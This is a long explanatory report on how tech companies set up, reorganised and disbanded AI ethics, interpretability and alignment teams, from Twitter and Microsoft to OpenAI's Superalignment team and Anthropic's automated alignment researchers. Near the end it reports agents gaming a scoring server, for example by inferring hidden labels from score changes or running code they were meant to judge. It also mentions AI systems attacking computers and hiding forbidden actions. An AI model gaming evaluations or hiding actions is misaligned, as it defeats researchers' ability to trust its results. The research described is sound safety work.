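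Its next major study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (October 2021), depended entirely on the company. The study tested whether the software that selects and orders posts favours some politicians. Twitter had kept a randomly chosen group of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts according to the study, on an unpersonalised feed that showed the newest posts first. The researchers could therefore compare the reach of the same politicians' posts with and without the algorithm. For example, if a party's posts reached 10 in every 1,000 users on the unpersonalised feed and 15 in every 1,000 of the others, the algorithm had amplified them by 50 percent.

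In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Users were randomly assigned to their feeds, so differences between the users could not explain this. The experiment didn't show the cause, which a team inside the company was best placed to find. The algorithm might have responded to how the parties wrote their posts or to how their supporters reacted.

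Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including nearly all of Chowdhury's team. He said he had no choice because the company was losing money. Outsiders could not take over the study of amplification, since only Twitter could assign its users to different feeds or see what all of them saw. By March 2023 even limited access to Twitter's data cost at least $42,000 a month, which was more than most researchers could pay. The price comes from a news item listed in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

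Outside researchers found partial substitutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared each participant's algorithmic Twitter feed with their chronological one. News outlets lost the most from the algorithm, perhaps because they post so often, and Musk gained the most. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) used observational data and found that highly toxic posts spread further. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts during the 2024 US election and a measure inspired by Twitter's own study. For its left-leaning accounts, Musk was among the people whose posts the algorithm held back most.

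The two results about Musk do not necessarily conflict, because the studies looked at different kinds of account in different years. But they show how much an outside audit depends on which accounts it uses. Test accounts that follow a handful of politicians show what a new user might see, and volunteers may differ from other users. Research on the question continued elsewhere, but with weaker evidence, because neither method can show what happens when millions of people live with a different feed for years, as Twitter's experiment could.

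The bounty was easier to continue. Chowdhury co-founded a non-profit organisation, Humane Intelligence, and in August 2023 she helped run a public "red-teaming" event at DEF CON, where visitors tried to make several companies' chatbots produce false, biased or dangerous answers. Like the bounty, the event relied on large numbers of outsiders with different backgrounds. The companies had to provide access to their models but did not have to share user data. However, the event tested chatbots rather than Twitter's feed.

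### Microsoft and Meta move staff into product groups

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its largest, in 2020. It helped product teams apply principles from a separate body, the Office of Responsible AI. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read these principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team would then show them how the principles applied, or write rules where none existed. It also designed *Judgment Call*, a role-playing game in which designers imagine how their product could hurt people, and released it online in a free toolkit.

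In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other parts of the company. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told the team in a recorded meeting that Microsoft's leaders were pressing him very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused. He denied that the team was going away and said that it was "evolving" and that more of its energy would go into the product teams. The roughly seven people who remained found it hard to carry out the team's plans. Microsoft laid them off on March 6, 2023.

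Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft's explanation that its product teams now had people "accountable for ensuring we put our A.I. principles into practice". The company said it had been adding such people for six years and that its total investment in responsible AI was growing. The Office of Responsible AI kept operating and could still write general rules, but the staff who specialised in working out what those rules meant for new products no longer worked together. One of them said the company would have no one looking at a product's design as a whole.

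The team's last major project suggests that it had limited influence even before the layoffs. In 2022 its researchers examined Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, and found that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's work. They proposed blocking the names of living artists or creating a marketplace where artists could sell their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it changed the tool in response to the team's concerns. If the employees are right, the team could examine the product and recommend changes, but product managers could still ignore its main recommendations.

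Meta broke up two teams. In September 2022 it ended Responsible Innovation, a group of about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in its products, and did not guarantee all of them new jobs, according to Fortune (2022). In November 2023 it dispersed its Responsible AI team. Reuters (2023) reported that most members would join the generative AI group and others would work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products, and that they would continue to work on preventing harm. Several of the team's former leaders had already left, according to Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*.

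Before the break-up, Meta's researchers helped develop "system cards", which describe how several models and rules work together in a product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits the company with formalising the idea, which rests on the argument that many risks arise from the whole system rather than any single model. Other companies now use the name for the documents they publish with new models. Meta also reported its tests for bias in detail when it released the language models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, all before November 2023. By 2025, Reuel and colleagues found only vague mentions of such tests in Meta's latest release.

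Reuel and colleagues saw a similar decline at Google and Anthropic, which suggests that pressures across the industry account for at least some of the decline around the time the team was lost. The former members are also difficult to follow through their publications. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 lists hundreds of contributors, and a safety researcher's name in such a list gives little idea of which questions that person was free to pursue.

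In May 2025 Meta split its generative AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Meta cut no jobs, but anyone who had joined the organisation from Responsible AI was reorganised again after 18 months.

### What repeated reorganisations cost ethics staff

Few researchers have studied this kind of disruption from the inside. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands. Four of the people interviewed refused to be recorded.

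The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The researchers approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people most afraid of their employers may therefore be missing, but those with grievances may have been more eager to talk. One of the four authors worked at Google Research.

Most of the ethics staff met little open hostility. Engineers said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff usually had no authority to delay a product, and managers were under pressure to launch on time. The companies also judged people by measures such as revenue or monthly users. An intern whom the study calls James had to look for proof that harm caused by his company's platform would cost it more than slowing the platform down, but he never saw evidence that strong. The study builds on earlier research by Metcalf, Moss and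 boyd, who argued that companies' faith in technical solutions, individual merit and the market held back ethics work.

With so little formal power, ethics staff relied on personal relationships. One, called Dave in the study, would find out who had the most influence in a product team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided words like "fairness" and told engineers she was there to help them make a better product. Such relationships take time to build and belong to one person, so a company can easily lose them when it moves people around.

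Several interviewees said their companies reorganised often. One of them, James, had three bosses in three months. He told the researchers he could not access knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating projects others had already tried. He thought managers experimented with the organisation chart much as they tested versions of a website, keeping whatever seemed to improve the numbers slightly.

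Ali and colleagues conclude that reorganisations cut ethics staff off from institutional memory and break up the relationships they need. The first claim rests largely on James's account, and any intern might struggle to learn a large company's history in three months. The second is more of an inference, but it fits well with what the other interviewees said about how they got things done. It also suggests that reorganisations can do harm that doesn't show up in headcount. If Microsoft or Meta moves an ethics specialist to a new group at the same salary, the specialist may still have to spend months finding out whom to persuade.

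The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. The poll was small and informal, so it proves little, but it is a reason to ask for evidence when a company says its product teams have taken over an ethics team's work.

A few interviewees worked at companies with a more formal system, in which product teams had to assess a new product's likely effects at the start and a committee reviewed anything sensitive. Most of these interviewees approved, and others pointed to privacy and security checks as a model. A required review can survive a change of managers better than a personal understanding can, because product teams have to go through it whether or not they know the ethics staff. It also takes some pressure off individuals. Dave had started the AI ethics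 work at a previous employer and left because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle if something went wrong, with nothing to protect him.

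## Interpretability research at OpenAI, 2018 to 2026

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, depend less on personal influence than ethics staff do. They can study any model whose internals they can access, and publish what they find. Chris Olah led a group of them at OpenAI in the late 2010s. He and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, and in 2021 they helped found a competitor, Anthropic, where he resumed the research. OpenAI published a few more interpretability papers in early 2021, then no major ones for about two years, before starting again with a largely different group.

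### Ten neurons that detect curves

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. In the kind Olah studied, each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from earlier neurons by weights, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive. Training adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a neuron will respond to. Olah's programme, Circuits, tried to find out what each neuron responded to in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with about 10,000 neurons. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described two steps, understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. He added that interpretability research did not generally aim to do this.

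In *Zoom In*, the programme's founding essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued that neurons track meaningful features of an image and that weights join these features into "circuits", small algorithms that a person can follow. They also expected different networks to develop similar features and circuits. Other researchers doubted that neurons were meaningful at all, so the group tested one modest example extensively.

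*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. Each responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, and less as the curve turns away from it. As one neuron stops responding, another starts, so together they cover every orientation. Olah had noticed these neurons in mid-2018. The researchers expected to study them for a week, but the work took months.

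The researchers ran most of the detailed tests on a single neuron. They first used a computer to generate images that would excite the neuron as much as possible, and the results were always curves, even when the process was set to favour variety. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. He labelled them as curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way or images with no curve, and the labels matched different levels of response. Some of the neuron's apparent errors were mistakes in his labelling. He had begun to see after-images after hundreds of curves, and a closer analysis found faint curves he had missed.

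The researchers also drew artificial curves, which let them vary one property at a time. These drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Sharp angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. Colour and brightness made little difference.

The evidence that the neurons detect curves was strong, but it had gaps. It was less clear when a neuron responded weakly or not at all, which was most of the time. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. They attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Tiny changes to a drawing could also alter the response sharply. The study covered ten neurons, a thousandth of the network.

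*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) took the second step, explaining the weights. The researchers traced how neurons that detect lines and edges combine into curve detectors. They then used this explanation to set a network's weights by hand, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as those in the trained network did. This suggests that the main points of their explanation are probably right.

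### A pause of about two years

*Curve Circuits* appeared on January 30, 2021, after Olah had left. Distill, the online journal that published the series, lists three more articles after it, and in March 2021 OpenAI researchers published another major paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. These late papers made the programme look more active than it was. OpenAI's next major interpretability paper came out about two years later, on May 9, 2023.

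Some of the group stayed at OpenAI, including Cammarata, the lead author of both curve papers, and his co-author Gabriel Goh, so the company still had people who knew the methods. But according to the papers' contribution statements, Olah noticed the curve family, ran the first experiments and worked out how lines and edges build curves. The programme may have stopped because Olah, who chose its questions, had left, or because OpenAI gave the remaining researchers other work.

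OpenAI's *Microscope* describes a public website the group had also built, with pictures of what excites every neuron in the main layers of several vision networks. Looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes. Each neuron had its own web address, so researchers elsewhere could check a claim about it immediately. OpenAI does not seem to have said publicly whether it still maintains the site. Losing it would do limited damage, since the software that draws the pictures is open source and most of the field has moved on to language models. But redrawing them all would take hundreds of hours of computing.

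Other researchers could return to InceptionV1, the original subject of the work, without the people who made Microscope. Gorton (2024), at a small San Francisco company, applied newer methods to the model and its curve detectors. She found that at least some neurons that had seemed meaningless helped to represent features that a person could understand.

### The programme at Anthropic

Anthropic began publishing its own series, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, in December 2021. According to *What is Anthropic's alignment research agenda?*, the first paper applied the idea of circuits to transformers, the type of network behind language models. The series kept the format of the Distill articles and part of their name, with informal notes on early results alongside the long papers.

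Language models were harder to interpret than InceptionV1 because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. For example, two neurons could represent three concepts if the first fired for cats, the second for dogs and both for cars. This works as long as cats and dogs rarely appear together, but anyone who studies only the first neuron will see it respond to both cats and cars.

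In 2023 Anthropic and several outside researchers tried to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activity of the first as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are above zero at any moment. Ideally each latent stands for one concept. By March 2025 Anthropic was using related methods to trace the steps its model Claude 3.5 Haiku took to answer a question. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* reports that this takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, and warns that some of what researchers see may come from their tools and not from the model.

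The work continued through 2026. In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections help predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts a model is using partway through its reasoning.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically focused mainly on understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it had shifted to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss misbehaviour. Another was a series of incidents in which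 AI systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking".

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes as a pivot away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neither company had disbanded its team. Both teams chose to give their original question lower priority and published their reasons, which outsiders can dispute. Companies rarely explain a decision to disband a team in such detail.

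### OpenAI starts again

In May 2023, OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. According to a note by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to analyse individual neurons in the much older GPT-2. The researchers gave GPT-4 passages that activated a neuron, and it wrote a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict where the neuron would activate in other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. This let them examine far more neurons than Cammarata could have sorted by hand.

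A year later, some of the same researchers pointed out a weakness in the score. They had found a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted firing on every "stop" would still score well, because it included every case where the feature did fire and the score penalized false positives only slightly.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, moved from neurons to latents. They started from Anthropic's 2023 design, which trains the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

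‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here x is the model's activity at one point in a text, z is the list of latents and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x from z. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents to penalize using many of them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty also shrinks latents that should be large, so OpenAI's group dropped it. They kept the k largest latents, set the rest to zero and trained on the error alone. If the latents were 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2 and k was 2, only the 5 and the 3 would remain.

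OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In large autoencoders, many latents stop firing and become useless. Without countermeasures, this happened to up to 90 percent of latents in the researchers' tests. Two fixes reduced this to 7 percent, leaving about 15 million working latents. Anthropic had recently trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million worked.

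The autoencoder still missed a great deal. When the group replaced GPT-4's activity at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power. The same autoencoder would have scored 98.2 percent on a measure that earlier researchers had used, but the group considered that score misleading. The group also said that many of the latents did not yet stand for a single concept.

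"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" came out in June 2024, weeks after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had hosted the work. Willison (2024) noticed that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month. The authors thanked another manager, David Farhi, for supporting them after the two left. They had evidently done most of the research before the team disbanded, so the paper shows that OpenAI let them finish but is little evidence of what it would fund next.

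The second group lost people too. By January 2025, Jeff Wu, who had managed the project's core researchers, was at Anthropic, and William Saunders, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, was at the evaluation organisation METR, according to the author list in Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Leo Gao, the first author of the autoencoder paper, and Dan Mossing, who also co-wrote the 2023 paper, stayed.

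### Models built to be read

OpenAI's next large project had six authors, including Gao and Mossing. The company announced it in November 2025 in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*. The team trained new models to be less tangled from the start, rather than trying to untangle a finished one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how they set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections for a researcher to follow.

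The researchers trained the models on computer code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without making its answers worse. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model of similar ability. When they removed only that part, the model failed.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The whole circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron fires at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the model, an attention head, which moves information between words, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching mark.

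The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a plausible diagram, because the prediction could easily have failed.

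The method is far from usable on commercial models. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect to ever build a leading model this way. They suggest using small sparse models to learn which mechanisms to look for in large ordinary ones, or training a sparse copy of a large model for one subject, such as deception. Early attempts to link sparse and ordinary models had some success on two of the simple tasks.

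OpenAI published the models and the circuits. It worked with Neuronpedia, an outside website, on a tool for viewing some of them, so this tool, unlike Microscope, is hosted outside OpenAI. By July 2026, outside researchers had used one of the models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) and found that they could explain a substantial share of its remaining weights one at a time, far more than in an ordinary model.

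### One agenda or two

The later papers at OpenAI draw more on Anthropic's work than on that of OpenAI's own earlier group. The 2024 paper cites at least seven papers and notes by Anthropic's team, including one with Olah as first author, but neither *Zoom In* nor the curve articles. The 2025 paper relies on Anthropic's account of superposition. It also credits Olah with first finding circuits in image models, though it gives the date as 2017, three years before *Zoom In*.

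A few people brought knowledge from the earlier work directly into the later work. Cammarata and Goh both co-wrote the 2023 paper, and in 2024 Goh suggested keeping only the largest latents, the change that distinguished OpenAI's autoencoders. The 2025 paper's acknowledgments list Olah, Goh and Wu, along with several of Olah's colleagues at Anthropic, for discussions. OpenAI got most of the agenda back from Anthropic, a competitor that had kept developing it and publishing the results. This would have been much harder if Anthropic had treated the research as a trade secret.

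In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were studying the same questions with nearly the same method. A year later their approaches had diverged. Anthropic was tracing circuits in a model that customers used, and accepted an approximate picture. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI objected that such methods hide complicated steps that nobody fully understands, and chose small models that they could explain completely. In its announcement, quoted on the blog mishka-discord, OpenAI said the goal was to "completely reverse engineer a model's computations" and conceded that this had so far been less immediately useful than reading a model's written reasoning.

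That goal is very close to the one Olah set out in 2020. When Anthropic restated its priorities in December 2026, the original aim of Circuits was clearer in OpenAI's most recent large interpretability paper than in the plans of the Anthropic team that had grown out of Olah's programme. By the strict definition, the two groups now have separate agendas, though they share many questions and disagree mainly about which to answer first.

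### OpenAI and Goodfire in 2026

How much interpretability research OpenAI was doing by late 2026 is less clear. The same blog quotes a November 2025 magazine article that names Mossing as the leader of the company's team for mechanistic interpretability, the kind that looks for circuits. A year later, none of the six newest entries on OpenAI's publications page was about interpretability. They covered subjects such as laboratory science and flaws in the Linux operating system. But the six entries spanned less than two weeks, so they are weak evidence that the work had slowed.

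In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff struggled to understand why the company's AI had caused security breaches, and its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that tries to explain why models behave as they do. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Anthropic had already invested in Goodfire.

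OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had sorted the 800 photographs of curves when he worked for OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside.

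## OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The team did OpenAI's early research on sparse autoencoders, but its agenda was much broader than interpretability. OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Some of its members moved to Anthropic, where they have since tested the team's central idea, an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI continued other parts of the agenda, but no one is now obviously responsible for several of the original questions.

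### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that training on people's ratings will stop working once models are much smarter than the raters. OpenAI thought such a "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade and admitted it had no way to control one.

The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of computing power so that it could work out how to align its more capable successors. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host summarized the plan as building a trustworthy AI researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

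To train such a system, the team needed a way to reward good research that people could not easily judge. One approach was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, a model might point out bugs in another model's code, so that a person only has to check those bugs. The team also wanted to understand generalization, here meaning how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. After training the system, they planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, they would test all these methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught the worst problems.

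Critics objected that the plan was circular, because nobody can trust a system with alignment research until it is aligned. Supporters answered that checking a proposed method should be easier than inventing one, and that people could still follow the work of a system about as capable as themselves. Critics also doubted that anyone knew how to safely run a million fast copies of such a system, even if one copy was harmless.

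Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. It included OpenAI's previous alignment team and researchers from elsewhere in the company. To meet OpenAI's standard for success, the team would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced other specialists in machine learning and safety. The four years end in July 2027.

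### What the 20 percent meant

OpenAI promised to put 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, toward "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem and said that many other teams would contribute. Many people took the 20 percent to be the team's budget, but the announcement did not clearly assign all of it to the team.

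Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. Six people familiar with its work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The company set computing budgets every quarter, and managers also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. One of the six said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

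Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent, according to one of these people. If OpenAI had secured computing power worth $1 billion by July 2023, the pledge would come to $200 million. That could mean $50 million a year, or very little for three years and most of the money in the fourth. In the second case, the team could go short of computing power for years without the company breaking its promise. The source said some people had even wondered whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years.

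In a 2024 letter to US senators, sent after the team had disbanded, OpenAI wrote that its 20 percent computing pledge was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still keeping the commitment. The 2023 announcement had mentioned other teams, which supports OpenAI's account of who could use the computing power. But the letter also described the purpose as "AI safety" in general. In 2023 OpenAI had reserved the 20 percent for superintelligence, and had described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and already under way. If that work counts too, OpenAI could meet the target without using any computing power on the questions the team was set up to answer.

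### The break-up

The team's mandate had depended heavily on Sutskever. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work and played no further role in leading the team. They described him as the team's only member with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of them said the shortages grew worse after the crisis, although another said the team had struggled from the start.

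Members began leaving before the team disbanded. William Saunders resigned in February 2024. That spring, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. They could not establish what the two had supposedly leaked.

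Sutskever and Leike resigned within a few days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work" as the stakes rose. They described an approach based on rigorous testing, close feedback and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more effort into testing the models it was developing than into theories about how to make future ones safe. Such testing can find many faults, but OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to prepare for models whose work people could no longer judge.

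Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team who was on leave from his university, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into other teams. He planned to spend his last months at OpenAI on watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so that people can later tell that an AI produced it. His project could continue without the team, but it was not one of the main questions in the 2023 plan.

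Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated that by August only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI were still at the company. He had left in April, so he was estimating from the outside, and his figures covered more than the Superalignment team. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. He said some of those who remained had joined other teams where they could do similar work. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

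### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's best-known research, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, came out in December 2023. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* examined whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. No such model existed to test, so the researchers used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the more capable one.

They trained the small model, the weak teacher, on the correct answers to a task. The teacher then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the best it could do. This is the strong ceiling. They scored the student by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

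PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right, the student gets 81 percent and the ceiling is 90 percent, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.7. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

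A student can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. The labels mainly show it which of its abilities to use, and it may find the teacher's mistakes harder to copy than the general pattern. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by changing what they trained the student to minimise:

(1 − α) × error against the teacher's label + α × error against the student's own best guess

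The number α sets how much weight training gives to the student's own predictions. With this addition, a student based on GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap on a typical language task when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2, compared with about 25 percent without it. The results were much weaker on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real alignment training. Simple training recovered only about a tenth of the gap on that task.

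The experiment gave researchers a simple way to study a problem that had been mostly theoretical, but it may make the problem look easier than it is. The large model's training data probably included a lot of human writing about the test tasks, whereas a future model might have to do things that nobody has written about. Such a model might also learn to imitate human mistakes, because its training data would contain so many of them. Researchers can calculate PGR only when somebody knows the correct answers.

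### Nine automated researchers

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, his co-author on the 2023 paper, moved to Anthropic. In April 2026 they and three colleagues published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), which combined weak-to-strong generalization with the plan to automate alignment research. The five researchers asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a small model to supervise a larger one.

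The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Both models were small enough that a training run took less than two hours. Each copy of Claude worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and could share findings and code with the others. A separate server held the correct test answers and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. The researchers gave every copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight, but otherwise let it choose its own experiments.

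Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the 60 percent teacher and 90 percent ceiling from the earlier example, the student would score about 67 percent at the researchers' PGR and 89 percent at the agents'. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, at a total cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

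Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new tasks, the best method reached 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking computer code, the latter about twice the human result. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the large model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, based on clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the large model agrees. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and uses the student's answers to correct them again. This raised Sonnet's score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspected that their way of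 eliciting Sonnet's opinions was too crude for the corrections to work. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues give its original PGR as 0.78. The method that scored 0.97 therefore seems not to have been tested at this scale.

The 0.97 figure probably overstates the methods' performance somewhat. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked, so they were effectively tuning their methods to the test. They also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. The results on new tasks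 are better evidence, because the researchers applied finished methods to them and allowed only minor adjustments.

When the researchers gave all nine agents the same starting point, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. A fixed workflow also held them back, because it led them to run full experiments before using small tests to check whether an idea was plausible.

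Automated research could also reduce how much knowledge of failed experiments is lost when a team disbands. People usually publish what worked and leave out what failed, so their successors repeat the failures. As Wen and colleagues point out, the agents record every failed experiment by default, and later agents can search those records.

### Ten known faults

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults that researchers already have tests for, including deception, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents read earlier research and then spent up to 48 hours devising ways to retrain a small model. A separate copy of Claude read their code before each run and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's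 answers.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the tests for each fault by taking the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that failed to improve even one test scored zero for that fault. They reported that the best methods closed 96 percent of the gap for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its success is measured. The best methods closed 82 percent for deception in the main run, but only 26 percent for sycophancy. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

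Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. The researchers' 30 ideas addressed seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own.

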